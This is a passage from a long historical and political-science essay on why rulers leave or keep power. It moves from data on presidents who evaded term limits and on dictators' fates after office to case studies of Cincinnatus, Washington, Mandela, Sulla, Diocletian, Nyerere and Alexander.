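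Twelve of the fifteen failed amendments failed because they met more resistance than the president had expected. People in an authoritarian country hide their opinions, so the president may not know how many of his supporters are pretending. An attempt to change the term limit also gives scattered opponents a single, easily understood thing to oppose. Protesters set fire to the parliament buildings in Burkina Faso and Paraguay. Frederick Chiluba of Zambia gave up his attempt the day before his bill was due to reach parliament, when he realised that it might lose.

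Courts did much less to stop presidents. They helped the president in about 30% of the successful attempts, and the only court that stopped one was Colombia's, which prevented Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010. *Overstaying Their Welcome* (Grothe and Vaughan 2026) describes a later case, in which Senegal's Constitutional Council blocked Macky Sall's attempt to postpone the election of February 2024. Campaigners had also pushed back hard, and the country voted in March.

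This supports the view that circumstances decide who leaves. If these presidents had all wanted power equally, about the same proportion might still have left, because the difference between Uribe in 2010 and Rahmon in 2016 was whether anybody could stop them. Ambition probably matters more to who tries to stay, but even then a president like Rawlings can work out the odds and keep quiet.

### Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026

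Grothe and Vaughan wrote their report for Freedom House, an American organisation that rates every country as Free, Partly Free or Not Free. As of July 2026, they counted at least 36 countries whose current head of state had changed the rules on term limits or benefited from a change. During 2025, the presidents of El Salvador, Djibouti, Chad, Cameroon, Guinea-Bissau and Côte d'Ivoire cleared the way to stay in office longer.

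More than 85% of the presidents who seek to prolong their rule govern countries rated Not Free, and the rest govern Partly Free ones. This percentage leaves out presidents who don't try to stay, so it isn't the chance that a president in a Not Free country will overstay. The rating also depends partly on how a country runs its elections, so overstaying can contribute to a Not Free rating.

Grothe and Vaughan also list 18 of the longest-serving rulers whose tenure owes much to evasion. By July 2026 they had ruled for a total of about 466 years, an average of 26 each. Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea had ruled for 47 years, Paul Biya of Cameroon for 44 and Yoweri Museveni of Uganda for 40. These men carry almost no weight in a table of departures because they are still in power.

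Staying in power can also be dangerous. Alpha Condé of Guinea used a new constitution to reset his term count and won a third term in 2020. The army overthrew him the next year. Guinea-Bissau's president, Umaro Sissoco Embaló, postponed an election for a year, and soldiers removed him when it took place in November 2025.

Zimbabwe is the clearest new case. Its 2013 constitution limited presidents to two five-year terms, so Emmerson Mnangagwa was due to leave in 2028. According to Human Rights Watch's *Zimbabwe Constitution Amended to Extend President’s Term* (2026), he signed a law on 7 July 2026 that lengthens the term to seven years and postpones the 2028 election to 2030. Parliament, not the voters, will then choose the president. The Zimbabwean's *Mnangagwa signs law extending his rule to 2030, scrapping direct presidential vote* (2026) reports that the National Assembly passed the final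 version by 226 votes to 41. The human rights lawyer Doug Coltart warned that a president might now be able to start a new seven-year term whenever parliament elects him.

Mnangagwa had publicly promised to leave office in 2028. In an interview in The Zimbabwean's *Mnangagwa defends Zimbabwe’s term extension after once pledging to leave office in 2028* (2026), he called the term extension a "collective decision" and denied that it was any individual's idea. Opponents went to court, and as of July 2026 he was on course to stay until 2030.

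Paul Kagame of Rwanda had presented his extension in the same way. His party collected 3.6 million signatures asking for it, and he said nothing about his plans until a referendum had approved the extension by 98.9%. He then told Rwandans that, since they had asked, "I can only accept." The new limit of two five-year terms will bind later presidents from the start, but Kagame may be able to stay until 2034. Presidents have a reason to say that other people want them to stay whether or not they want to stay themselves, so such statements are poor evidence of ambition. An early promise to leave is also poor evidence, because a president gives up nothing until it is time to go.

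### Leaders who weakened their democracies

Even leaders who have begun to dismantle the checks on their power, who should be among the hardest to remove, often leave office. *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* (Corrales and Stokes, 2026) identifies 27 episodes since 1999, in 22 countries, in which an elected president or prime minister eroded democracy. In 20 of them, the leader left before the country became a full autocracy, and 15 of the 20 successors then halted the damage or began to reverse it.

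Six of the 20 leaders lost an election, including Viktor Orbán, whom Hungarian voters removed in April 2026 after 16 years. Another six left because of term limits. Most of the others left after pressure from their own parties or from street protests, as when the African National Congress made Jacob Zuma resign in South Africa in 2018. Impeachment rarely worked because these leaders' parties usually controlled the legislature.

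About three-quarters of the leaders on this list left office, though all had taken more power than their constitutions gave them. None of the routes out of office that Corrales and Stokes describe consists of a leader deciding that he has had enough. The closest example is perhaps Andrés Manuel López Obrador of Mexico, who obeyed his term limit in 2024. According to Corrales and Stokes, he was persuaded to leave because a successor he had chosen from his own party would take over.

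The 27 leaders stayed in power for nine years on average, so these departures weren't quick. Corrales and Stokes also include only countries that were democracies when the erosion began, where voters still had some means of removing their leaders. They leave out Russia because most scholars don't think it had become democratic enough in the 1990s to count. In Nicaragua and Venezuela, the leaders ended democracy, and after that elections could no longer remove them. Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela lost power only when the United States removed him.

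### All rulers since 1875

*Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, presents a dataset of the people who held power, whatever their titles, in 188 democracies and dictatorships between 1875 and 2004. Each of its 3,025 entries covers one spell in power. In 169 of these the leader was still in office, and in three it is unknown how the leader left. The other 2,853 ended in a known way.

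About 69% of these terms in office ended according to the country's rules. Another 20% ended when people inside the country broke the rules to remove the leader, usually by force. About 6% of the leaders died of natural causes in office, 3% were removed by another state, and 2% retired because of illness.

The 69% includes rulers who retired voluntarily, reached term limits or lost elections. Goemans and colleagues put all three in one category, so the dataset can't show what share gave up power willingly. Democracies also change leaders far more often than dictatorships do, so they contribute more exits to the figure. Half of all spells lasted less than two years. A country that replaces its prime minister every other year adds 20 regular exits in 40 years, while a dictator who rules for the same 40 years adds at most one.

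Goemans and colleagues also recorded what happened to each leader in the year after losing power.

| How the leader left | Leaders | Unpunished | Exiled | Imprisoned | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| According to the rules | 1,893 | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Removed in breach of the rules | 567 | 19% | 43% | 18% | 20% |
| Removed by another state | 72 | 22% | 54% | 22% | 1% |

The gap between the first two rows gives rulers a reason to leave by the rules while they still can. But leaving that way is much harder for some than for others. Leaders who came to power irregularly, for example in a coup, were more than three times as likely as others to lose it irregularly.

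Retirement is probably riskier for a dictator than the 7% in the first row suggests. Most of the people in that row were never dictators. The dictators among them could choose when to leave, and those who expected prison had good reason to stay, so the ones who left by the rules were probably those with the least to fear. The dataset also covers only the first year after a ruler leaves office. It lists Augusto Pinochet of Chile as unpunished because he stepped down as president in 1990 and the British police didn't arrest him until 1998.

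The leaders whose countries became democracies between 1974 and 2004 are a closer comparison. Goemans and colleagues list 56 such transitions. Three of the leaders were still in power and two died naturally. Of the other 51, 34 went unpunished in the first year, and 17 went into exile, went to prison or were killed. So a leader who gave way to democracy, or whom democrats pushed out, had about a one in three chance of punishment, five times the risk in the first row of the table. That risk could keep many rulers in an exit dilemma.

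Punishment also seems to have been bad for the new democracies. Seven of the 17 that followed a punished leader later collapsed, compared with seven of the 34 that followed an unpunished one. These are small numbers, and already unstable countries may be more likely to punish a fallen ruler.

### Dictators who left alive

A group of political scientists has compiled a list of only autocratic rulers, covering 265 regimes in 122 countries between 1950 and 2019. In 181 of the 472 changes of leader they recorded (38%), the old ruler was still alive and left more or less by agreement.

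The figure of 181 is the closest thing to a count of dictators who gave up power, but it is too high. It includes rulers who followed a custom their party would have enforced, such as Mexico's presidents under the Institutional Revolutionary Party, who each served one term. Others may have agreed to leave because their colleagues were about to remove them. Some kept most of their power after stepping down. No published count seems to separate the dictators who could have stayed but chose to leave. Historians have made that judgment about individual rulers, such as Diocletian in Rome and Julius Nyerere in Tanzania.

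The same researchers found that the more powerful a ruler had been, the less likely he was to retire voluntarily. The most dominant rulers mostly died in office or were overthrown in coups and revolts.

The evidence suggests that the most powerful rulers were less likely than others to give up power. This counts against the simplest version of the view that ambition has natural limits, in which great power satisfies people as a large meal does. It doesn't prove that power makes people want more. Nobody can force the most powerful rulers to retire, they may have made more enemies on the way up, and unusually ambitious people may be more likely to become dominant. Any of these would produce the same pattern even if rulers' desires never changed.

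### Out of office and still in power

Some rulers give up their title but keep their power, and a count based on official titles would treat them as having stepped down. Rafael Trujillo, the dictator of the Dominican Republic, wasn't president between 1938 and 1942 but still ran the country, so Goemans and colleagues count him as its leader for those years. Otherwise, their dataset would show him giving up power in 1938 and regaining it in 1942.

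For a time in Japan, an emperor could gain power by leaving the throne. Emperors in the eleventh century spent much of their time on ceremonies, while regents from the Fujiwara family, into which the emperors married, controlled the government. In 1086 the emperor Shirakawa gave the throne to his seven-year-old son. As a retired emperor he had his own household, officials and estates, and no regent. He dominated the court for most of the 43 years until his death, during the reigns of his son, grandson and great-grandson. Several later emperors copied him.

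In 1988, two years before he stepped down as Singapore's first prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew said that anyone who expected him to go into permanent retirement "really should have their heads examined". He said he would get up even from his grave if he felt that something was going wrong. He created an advisory post for himself so that he could follow the next government's main decisions and intervene in them. He had also planned for the next two generations of leaders. Lee gave up the top job while he was strong and healthy, which few rulers of his kind have done, but he arranged things so that he would lose little by leaving.

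The Russian constitution allowed only two consecutive presidential terms, so in 2008 Vladimir Putin became prime minister and Dmitry Medvedev became president. Grothe and Vaughan call this *castling*, after the chess move. Putin returned to the presidency in 2012. In Togo, President Faure Gnassingbé went further by moving power out of the presidency. A new constitution in 2024 turned the country into a parliamentary system, and he took a new post at the head of the government with sweeping authority and no term limit.

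When a ruler leaves a loyal successor in charge, the successor can stop being loyal. This may be why four of the six attempts that Versteeg and colleagues counted failed. In Angola, for example, President José Eduardo dos Santos's term was due to end in 2002, but he put off the presidential election until 2012. In 2010 he brought in a new constitution that entitled him to two more terms, of which he used only one. In 2017, after 38 years in power, he retired in favour of his defence minister, João Lourenço, but remained head of the ruling party. Within months Lourenço had dismissed dos Santos's daughter as head of the state oil company, and by the end of 2018 he had replaced dos Santos as party leader.

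The researchers who counted the 472 changes of leader also studied how much power retired dictators typically keep. To measure a ruler's power, they divided the number of publications that mention the ruler each year by the number that mention the best-known living politician in the same country who has never held the top job. If 300 publications mention the ruler and 100 mention that politician, the ratio is 3, which is about the average. Their index of personal power is the logarithm of this ratio.

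They then compared each ruler with himself, before and after the death of his most influential living predecessor. This avoids the problem that regimes with retired leaders differ in many ways from regimes without them. Most of the deaths were from illness, so their timing had little to do with politics. A ruler's power was lower while a typical predecessor was alive than after he died, by about 17% of a standard deviation in the short run and about 24% in the long run. (A standard deviation measures how much rulers ordinarily differ from one another.) Predecessors from an earlier regime that had been overthrown did not lower the ruler's power, which suggests that the effect comes from the influence of people who left on good terms.

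This fall is modest. By the researchers' rough conversion, it goes with a reign about nine months shorter and a yearly coup risk of about 6% instead of 5.2%. Mentions in books are also an imperfect measure of power, since a ruler may become more famous because a better-known elder is no longer there to write about. But the researchers found a plausible mechanism. New rulers who followed a powerful predecessor brought fewer new people into the cabinet, and the ministers whom the predecessor had appointed had more influence.

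The average retired dictator therefore seems closer to dos Santos than to Shirakawa. He can protect some allies and obstruct some appointments, but he no longer governs. Most lost real power by leaving, though not all of it. Their remaining influence was strongest in regimes with an established ruling party and close to zero where power depended on one man, probably because a retired ruler needs an organisation to act through.

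Retired rulers sometimes use their remaining influence to make others leave office. Plutarco Elías Calles dominated Mexican politics for six years after his presidency ended in 1928, until Lázaro Cárdenas became president and exiled him. Cárdenas left office when his term ended in 1940. When a later president, Miguel Alemán, was considering a second term, Cárdenas helped organise discontented members of the ruling party behind a rival candidate. Alemán gave up the idea and offered the party a compromise successor.

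## Why Cincinnatus, Washington and Mandela left

People who think a ruler can be satisfied with the power he has usually cite Cincinnatus, George Washington and Nelson Mandela. How well each example supports this view depends on what he could have kept, what pressure he faced to leave, what he gained by leaving and how much power he still had afterwards. Sulla and Diocletian are a harder test, because they gave up almost absolute power.

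### Cincinnatus

In 458 BC the Aequi, a people who lived east of Rome, surrounded a Roman consul and his army on Mount Algidus. The Romans appointed Lucius Quinctius Cincinnatus dictator, an office with wide emergency powers for up to six months. Livy, who wrote his history of Rome, *Ab urbe condita*, more than four centuries later, says the Senate's messengers found Cincinnatus ploughing or digging a ditch on his four-acre farm. Cincinnatus rescued the army, entered Rome in triumph and resigned on his sixteenth day in office.

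Cincinnatus resigned with about five and a half months left in his term, and he probably couldn't have kept power beyond it. The historian Bret Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, counts about 85 dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC and finds that none ended with the dictator seizing the state. Dictators couldn't make laws alone, the other magistrates stayed in office, and the soldiers were citizens who had served under their commander for a few months at most. A dictator who solved the crisis quickly and resigned early also won a reputation for public spirit, which helped his career more than a few idle months in charge.

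The historian Mark Wilson found only one dictator in 66 cases who tried to stay beyond his mandate, according to a 2022 review of Wilson's *Dictator*. Díaz Fernández (2023), in another review, adds that custom probably enforced the limit, since there seems to have been no written law. Cincinnatus's resignation therefore reveals little about what he wanted. Suppose half of the 66 dictators were content to go home, and all of them did. Then 32 of the 33 who wanted more power also left. A resignation would raise the probability that a dictator was content only from 50% to 33/65, or about 51%. If only one in twenty ambitious rulers left an office, a resignation from it would raise that probability from 50% to about 95%.

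Livy says that Cincinnatus would have resigned at once, rather than after sixteen days, if a trial involving his family hadn't detained him. His son Caeso had gone into exile after a man named Volscius accused him of a fatal assault. Livy thinks the accusation was false, because Caeso was away with the army at the time and the supposed victim had died of a long illness. The family wanted to prosecute Volscius, but the tribunes, officials elected to protect ordinary citizens, kept blocking the trial. Once Cincinnatus was dictator, Livy says, they were too afraid of him to interfere. The court convicted Volscius, who went into exile, and Cincinnatus then resigned.

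After returning to his farm, Cincinnatus stood unsuccessfully for a place among the ten men who were to govern Rome in 450 BC. In 439 BC, when he was about 80, the Senate asked him to be dictator again, this time against Spurius Maelius, a rich man whom the senators accused of plotting to become king. Livy says he refused at first, then gave in when the senators praised his wisdom and courage. His deputy killed Maelius, and Cincinnatus resigned after 21 days.

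Much of this may be legend. In Livy's account the army leaves Rome around sunset, each man carrying twelve stakes and five days' food, and reaches Mount Algidus, about 20 miles away, by midnight. *A Dictionary of Greek and Roman Biography and Mythology*, a Victorian reference work, notes that the German historian Niebuhr had pointed out the story's "inconsistencies and impossibilities". The story also resembles a rescue in 217 BC, when the dictator Fabius saved another commander named Minucius. If true, it supports the view that circumstances decide who leaves, with some help from esteem. True or not, it gave later leaders a famous example to copy.

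### Washington

George Washington had his best chance to seize power nine months before he resigned his command. In March 1783, officers of the American army at Newburgh, New York, were angry that they hadn't been paid, and an anonymous letter urged them to defy Congress. Washington called them together and talked them out of it. The year before, he had sharply rebuked a colonel who suggested that he become king. By the time he returned his commission to Congress in December, most of his soldiers had gone home, so he was giving up much less power than he had already declined to use.

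In his *Resignation Address*, Washington told Congress that he was resigning "with satisfaction" a post he had accepted with diffidence. He closed by saying that he had finished the work assigned to him and was leaving "all the employments of public life" (The History Place). In its reply, Congress praised him for always respecting the rights of the civil power (American Revolution Institute, *United States Congress to George Washington*, 2021). People compared him to Cincinnatus, and the painter Benjamin West later reported that even George III, the king he had defeated, called him "the greatest character of the age", according to McDonald's *Cincinnatus Reborn*.

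This admiration helped to bring him back. Hillman's *Resignation of Military Commission* describes how the delegates who met in 1787 to write a constitution wanted Washington there and unanimously made him their president, and how the country unanimously chose him as its first president in 1789. But he can hardly have resigned in 1783 to win the presidency, because the office didn't exist yet. He had also publicly promised to stay out of politics, and he worried that people would accuse him of ambition if he broke his word by accepting. Alexander Hamilton told him that it would be inglorious to protect his glory by refusing. On his way to office, Washington wrote to his friend Henry Knox that he felt like "a culprit who is going to the place of his execution".

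Washington wanted to leave after one term. In May 1792 he told James Madison that he was growing old, that his health and perhaps his mind were getting weaker, and that he would rather work on his farm with a spade than stay in office. He asked Madison to draft a farewell address, but worried that announcing his departure might look like manoeuvring for an invitation to remain. Hamilton, Madison and Thomas Jefferson all urged him to stay because the new government was fragile and its leaders were quarrelling. Hamilton also warned that leaving would be "critically hazardous" to his reputation, although resigning his command in 1783 had enhanced it.

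Washington found his second term worse than his first. Jefferson's notes of a cabinet meeting in August 1793 describe him losing his temper over newspaper attacks and swearing that he would "rather be on his farm than to be made emperor of the world". In May 1796 he wrote to John Jay, the former chief justice, that his troubles had "worn away my mind more than my body". A month later he told Hamilton that he didn't want "infamous scribblers" to keep abusing him in the press. In September he published the Farewell Address, which Hamilton had largely rewritten from Madison's draft, and gave his age as one reason for retiring.

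No law limited the number of terms, and Washington would probably have won a third. He left in March 1797, aged 65, after an election in which John Adams beat Jefferson by 71 electoral votes to 68. He kept no office and had no control over his successor. He went back to Mount Vernon, his estate of about 8,000 acres, where he still commanded more than 300 enslaved people.

Politicians of Washington's time were expected to sound reluctant, and the example of Paul Kagame shows how little such statements can be worth. But Washington made many of his in private, to people who were trying to persuade him to stay, and he acted on them. After leaving the presidency, he agreed in 1798, when war with France seemed likely, to command the army again, on condition that he needn't join it until there was an emergency. In 1799, when the governor of Connecticut asked him to run for president, he refused.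 He wrote that his opponents would accuse him of concealed ambition and that he wouldn't win a single vote from their side.

The argument that life is short also fits Washington well. He had once told the Marquis de Lafayette, a French general who had fought beside him, that he came from a short-lived family. He died in December 1799, before a third term would have ended in March 1801. His case also supports the view that ambition has natural limits, since he enjoyed office less the longer he held it. He left in 1797 mainly because of age and fatigue. His sense of duty had mostly had the opposite effect, keeping him in office four years longer than he wanted.

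### Mandela

Nelson Mandela became president of South Africa in May 1994, at 75, after 27 years in prison for his part in the struggle against white rule. The 1996 constitution allowed a president two five-year terms. His party, the African National Congress, won about two-thirds of the vote in 1999, so he could almost certainly have stayed until 2004. He also had nothing to fear from the next government if he left.

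*Dare Not Linger* (2017), the account of his presidency that Mandela drafted and the writer Mandla Langa completed, describes how three senior ANC leaders told Mandela that the party wanted him as president. He advised them to find someone much younger who knew the modern world better. He wrote that he had always admired people who served their communities "even though they held no office whatsoever in government or society". He eventually accepted, but made it clear before he took office that he would serve only one term.

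He then gave up power in stages. He left much of the daily business of government to his deputy, Thabo Mbeki, whom he described in 1997 as the country's real ruler. That December he stepped down as leader of the ANC, and Mbeki was elected unopposed. In his closing speech, Mandela warned that a leader with no opponent may be tempted to settle scores and surround himself with people who always agree with him. Anthony Sampson's authorised biography, *Mandela* (1999), describes how he had leaned towards Cyril Ramaphosa as his successor but accepted his senior colleagues' preference for Mbeki, so he did not choose Mbeki as a way to keep control.

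Mandela stepped down in June 1999, a month before his 81st birthday. A man of 80 can expect to live perhaps seven more years, and a second term would have taken five of them. For a president of 45 with 30 years ahead, the same five years would be only a sixth of the time left. Mandela had also long missed having a private life. He regretted how little he had been able to be a father to his children, and on his 80th birthday he had married Graça Machel, the widow of Mozambique's first president.

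Mandela kept little except his fame, which gave him more influence than most presidents have. When he criticised the government's slow response to AIDS, ANC leaders attacked him at a party meeting in 2002, and he couldn't do much about it. In 2004, at 85, he announced that he was retiring from his retirement, and told people who wanted him for events, "Don't call me, I'll call you." A second term would have ended that year, so he had been healthy enough to serve one, at least in the way he had served the first.

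Of the three, Mandela is the best example of a ruler giving up power voluntarily, because he would have been safe whether he stayed or left, was sure to win a second term, and had no legal duty to leave. Esteem probably mattered to him, but he was already among the most admired people in the world and would have lost little of that admiration by serving again. His promise to serve only one term and his age explain more of his decision. But his case doesn't show that having power satisfied his desire for it, because he seems never to have wanted the presidency much.

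### Sulla

Lucius Cornelius Sulla marched his army on Rome twice, won a civil war and in 82 BC forced the Romans to revive the dictatorship for him, after a gap of more than a century. According to Devereaux, it was really a new office. It had no time limit, its holder could make laws by decree, and the tribunes couldn't block him. The assembly that voted for it knew that Sulla's soldiers had just killed thousands of his opponents.

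Three years later Sulla resigned. He dismissed his bodyguard and walked about the forum with a few friends, offering to explain his actions to anybody who asked. Appian, writing more than two centuries later in *Civil Wars*, finds this almost incredible. Sulla's victims included ninety senators and 2,600 knights, the next rank, and he had taken the property of many families. Yet he left voluntarily, and Appian believes that he was still healthy and had nothing to fear. Appian concludes that he was "satiated with war, with power, with city affairs" and had come to love the country, where he hunted and fished.

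This is the clearest ancient claim that someone satisfied a large appetite for power. But Appian was guessing about a man who had died long before, and his own account suggests why Sulla could retire safely. About 120,000 of Sulla's former soldiers lived in Italy on money and land he had given them, and another 10,000 supporters were ready in Rome. All of them hoped to escape punishment for what they had done under him, and they thought their own safety depended on his. Most rulers who step down have to rely on a successor's promise, but Sulla didn't need one because he had these men to protect him.

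Sulla also kept using power after he retired. Plutarch writes in *Life of Sulla* that ten days before his death, Sulla settled a dispute in the town of Dicaearchia and gave it a code of laws. The day before he died, he heard that a magistrate there was refusing to pay a public debt, summoned him, and had servants strangle him. His retirement was therefore partly nominal, but not entirely. He had allowed free elections for the consuls, and when Marcus Lepidus, whom he distrusted, was about to win, Plutarch says he did no more than scold Pompey, the young general who had campaigned for Lepidus.

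Sulla's reasons for leaving are uncertain. Appian claims he was in good health, but this is harder to believe because he died within about a year of resigning, at 60, and Plutarch describes an abscess that burst while he was shouting in his last days. Wilson thinks Sulla left because he believed he had completed his task of reforming the constitution. If Wilson is right, Sulla's desire for power was satiable, though he killed thousands of people before it was satisfied.

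A story in Appian suggests that a ruler's retirement could also discourage others from retiring. After Sulla retired, a boy followed him home one day, shouting insults. Sulla put up with it calmly, but remarked that the boy would prevent any later holder of such power from giving it up.

### Diocletian and Maximian

The emperor Diocletian came to power in AD 284, after fifty years in which armies had made and killed emperors in quick succession. He eventually shared the empire with three colleagues. He and Maximian were the senior emperors, titled Augustus, and Galerius and Constantius were their juniors. On 1 May 305 Diocletian told his soldiers near Nicomedia, in what is now Turkey, that he was giving up power, and Maximian did the same in Milan that day. Galerius and Constantius became the senior emperors, and two new juniors took their places.

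The Christian writer Lactantius, who lived through these events and hated Diocletian for persecuting Christians, gives two reasons. Diocletian had been gravely ill for most of 304, and Galerius then threatened him with war unless he abdicated. In New Advent's translation, Diocletian objects that retirement would be unsafe because he must have made many enemies during his long reign, then gives way in tears. Lactantius can't have known what the two men said in private, but the speech shows that people at the time understood the exit dilemma.

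Nappo (2018), in *On Diocletian's So-Called Abdication*, argues that Diocletian planned his departure by November 303, before he fell ill. Several ancient writers mention an agreement that he and Maximian made in the temple of Jupiter in Rome. Officials also changed the count of Maximian's years in power so that both men completed twenty at once, which nobody had done for earlier anniversaries. Nappo also argues that illness doesn't explain why Diocletian waited until he was recovering to leave, or why Maximian, who wasn't ill, had to leave too. The new count may only have been meant to let the two men share a celebration, but together these points make a strong case. On this account, Diocletian left to solve the empire's long-standing problem of succession, by making it happen on a fixed day while the old rulers were alive to supervise.

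They did supervise. Inscriptions after 305 call the two men "senior Augusti" and often name them before the reigning emperors. In 308, with several men fighting over the throne, Diocletian served as consul and attended a conference at Carnuntum on the Danube. Maximian asked him there to take power again, but Diocletian refused. According to the *Epitome de Caesaribus*, a short late Roman history of the emperors, he replied that nobody who could see the cabbages he had planted himself would suggest such a thing.

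Diocletian's refusal to return to power in 308 is better evidence about his desires than his abdication in 305. When he abdicated, he could only guess what private life would be like. By 308 he had lived it for three years, could compare it with twenty years of ruling, and preferred growing cabbages. The throne was also less attractive by then, because he would have had to fight a civil war to hold it. But other men were willing to fight for it, including some with far weaker claims.

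Diocletian settled quarrels between rulers in 308, after he had retired, but his influence didn't last. A few years later the emperor Maximinus Daza banished Diocletian's daughter Valeria after she refused to marry him. Lactantius says that Diocletian repeatedly asked for her release and that Daza ignored him.

Maximian is the most useful comparison here, because he left the same office as Diocletian on the same day and under the same arrangement. He was probably a few years younger than Diocletian, and most ancient sources report that he went unwillingly. When his son Maxentius seized Rome in 306, Maximian came out of retirement. He fell out with his son, and at Carnuntum Diocletian made him step down again. In 310 he tried to take power from Constantine, his son-in-law, and failed. He died soon afterwards, probably because Constantine forced him to kill himself.

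Diocletian and Maximian retired under the same arrangement, but Diocletian stayed retired for the rest of his life, while Maximian returned in less than two years. If circumstances alone decided who leaves and who stays away, they should have behaved alike. Their circumstances did differ in one way. The settlement of 305 had passed over Maximian's son Maxentius, who had a grievance and an army, while Diocletian had only a daughter. But Maximian made his last attempt to regain power against his son-in-law, when his son was no longer helping him. The simplest explanation is Maximian's own appetite for power.

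Lactantius says that Galerius also meant to resign after his own twentieth anniversary in power and enjoy a safe old age, but he died in 311, the year before the anniversary.

### Nyerere

Julius Nyerere led Tanganyika to independence in 1961 and resigned as prime minister after about six weeks to rebuild his party. He returned as president before the end of 1962 and governed the country, which became Tanzania in 1964, until 1985. He then stepped down at 63 in favour of Ali Hassan Mwinyi, though no rival was in a position to remove him.

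Nyerere let his successor, Mwinyi, govern, even when he disagreed with him. His exit looks nominal for the first five years, because he remained chairman of the ruling and only legal party until 1990, and the constitution placed the party above the government. But Mwinyi soon changed the policy that mattered most to Nyerere. Tanzania was in a severe economic crisis, and Nyerere had refused for years to accept the conditions of the International Monetary Fund, which wanted the government to loosen its control of the economy. Mwinyi agreed to a loan on such conditions in 1986. Nyerere disliked this and could have used his position as party chairman to fight it, but he did not.

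Nyerere gave up the party chair in 1990 and never tried to return, though he helped Benjamin Mkapa win the party's nomination for president in 1995. He was mediating in Burundi's civil war when he died in 1999, and Mandela took over from him. Failure may have encouraged him to leave the presidency in 1985, because he wouldn't sign a loan agreement that Tanzania couldn't avoid, and leaving let somebody else sign it. His case supports the natural-limits view, though less strongly than Mandela's, since he gave up power over five years and kept a means of getting it back.

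### Esteem, age, health and obligation

| Departure | Age | Years he lived afterwards | Health | Promise or rule to leave | Admired for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cincinnatus, 458 BC | about 60 | about 28 | good | custom | yes |
| Washington, 1783 | 51 | 16 | good | promise | yes |
| Washington, 1797 | 65 | under 3 | tired | none | yes |
| Mandela, 1999 | 80 | 14 | fair | promise | yes |
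| Sulla, 79 BC | 59 | about 1 | accounts differ | none | caused amazement |
| Diocletian, 305 | about 60 | 6 to 11 | recovering from illness | agreement with Maximian | caused amazement |
| Maximian, 305 | about 55 | 5 | good | agreement with Diocletian | little |
| Nyerere, 1985 | 63 | 14 | good | none | yes |

Health explains the least. Only Diocletian had certainly been gravely ill, and he had probably decided to abdicate before he fell ill. Age matters more, because all these men except Washington in 1783 were old by the standards of their time, and another term would have taken much of the life they had left. But many old rulers stay, including Paul Biya, who was still president of Cameroon at 93.

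Esteem helps to explain why Cincinnatus resigned and why Washington resigned the first time, but it can't be the general explanation either. In *Dictator*, Wilson argues that Sulla was also following the example of the early dictators when he resigned, but Sulla's name still became an insult in Roman politics. Diocletian's contemporaries thought his abdication unprecedented, so he can't have counted on their admiration. Mandela's case suggests that a promise is easier to keep when people are watching, but Maximian broke his as soon as he had an opportunity.

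The most common factor was a finishing point that the ruler had accepted in advance. Cincinnatus had a siege to lift, Washington a war to win, Mandela one term to serve, Sulla a constitution to rewrite, and Diocletian an anniversary to reach. The obligation to stop at that point explains their departures better than esteem, age or health. It is fragile, though, because a ruler can always decide that the task needs another five years, and no outside force made Sulla or Diocletian admit that he had finished.

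These men also had interests outside politics. Washington thought about his farm throughout his presidency, Sulla liked to fish, and Diocletian grew vegetables. Each seems to have placed a higher value on private life than the hypothetical ruler who stayed in office even when leaving was safe.

All of them could also leave in reasonable safety. This is the strongest evidence for the circumstances view, because it is hard to find a ruler who left willingly while expecting prison or death. But their own wishes must have made them go, because Mandela and Washington would have been at least as secure in office, and Sulla controlled the army and the law.

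These cases count against the strongest form of the view that ambition grows with success, which holds that power always makes people want more. Maximian fits that view, and a suspicious observer might have thought Washington did too when he returned in 1789. The cases are weaker evidence of how often ambition runs out, because historians remember these men for being unusual. Of the seven, only Sulla and Diocletian, both ancient Romans, clearly fought their way to supreme power and then gave it up.

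## Leaders who did not stop: Alexander, Caesar, Napoleon and Museveni

Alexander the Great, Julius Caesar, Napoleon and Yoweri Museveni of Uganda all had chances to stop, and none of them stopped willingly. Several causes can make a ruler's ambition seem to grow with success, as theirs did. He may have a large appetite for power that having power does not reduce. He may have wanted the same thing all along and gone after more of it as more came within reach. His idea of enough may have risen with what he had. What he did to gain power may have made leaving more dangerous. Or he may have needed new victories to keep what he had already won.

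The best evidence for telling these causes apart is how a ruler responded when offered a way out. A ruler who stays out of fear should accept a safe exit, while one whose power depends on his victories should refuse even generous terms if they make him look beaten.

### Alexander

Alexander became king of Macedonia in 336 BC, when he was 20, and invaded the Persian empire two years later. The best surviving account is Arrian's *Anabasis of Alexander*. Arrian, a Greek who held high office under the Romans, wrote more than four centuries later, but he relied mainly on the accounts of Ptolemy and Aristobulus, who had both marched with Alexander.

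Alexander's stated aim was limited at first. After beating the Persian king Darius at Issus in 333 BC, he wrote to him that he had crossed into Asia to take revenge for Persian attacks on Greece. But in the same letter he called himself lord of all Asia and told Darius never again to address him as an equal. Either two victories in under two years had enlarged his aims, or revenge had been the publicly acceptable part of a larger plan from the start.

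The next year, Darius offered him a way to stop. He would pay 10,000 talents to ransom his captured family, give up all the land west of the Euphrates, and let Alexander marry his daughter. Parmenio, a senior general, is supposed to have said that he would accept if he were Alexander. Alexander replied that he would too, if he were Parmenio.

Alexander may have refused the offer partly out of confidence, not just appetite. If the western provinces were worth 10k to him and the whole empire 30k, then on the bounded curve w/(w + k) the offer is worth about 0.909 and the whole empire about 0.968, so he should have fought on only if his chance of winning was above 94%. If every province counted the same to him, one chance in three would have been enough. He had already won both his great battles against the Persians, so he might have put his chances very high.

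In 326 BC, Alexander reached the river Hyphasis in the Punjab, now called the Beas. He heard that the country beyond it was fertile and had more elephants than any he had seen, and he wanted to go on, but his soldiers didn't. In the speech Arrian gives him, Alexander told his officers that the Ganges and the eastern sea were not far off, and that their empire would soon end only where the earth did. He added that if they turned back, the nations they hadn't conquered would stir up revolt among those they had. This is Hobbes's argument about security, and it can justify attacking any neighbour who is still independent.

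An officer named Coenus answered for the men. He said that most of those who had set out were dead, the majority from disease, and that the rest longed to see their families. He suggested that Alexander go home and then, if he liked, start another expedition with younger soldiers. Many of the officers wept. Alexander shut himself in his tent until the third day, hoping that the army would change its mind. When it didn't, he made a sacrifice for the crossing, got bad omens and announced that they would turn back.

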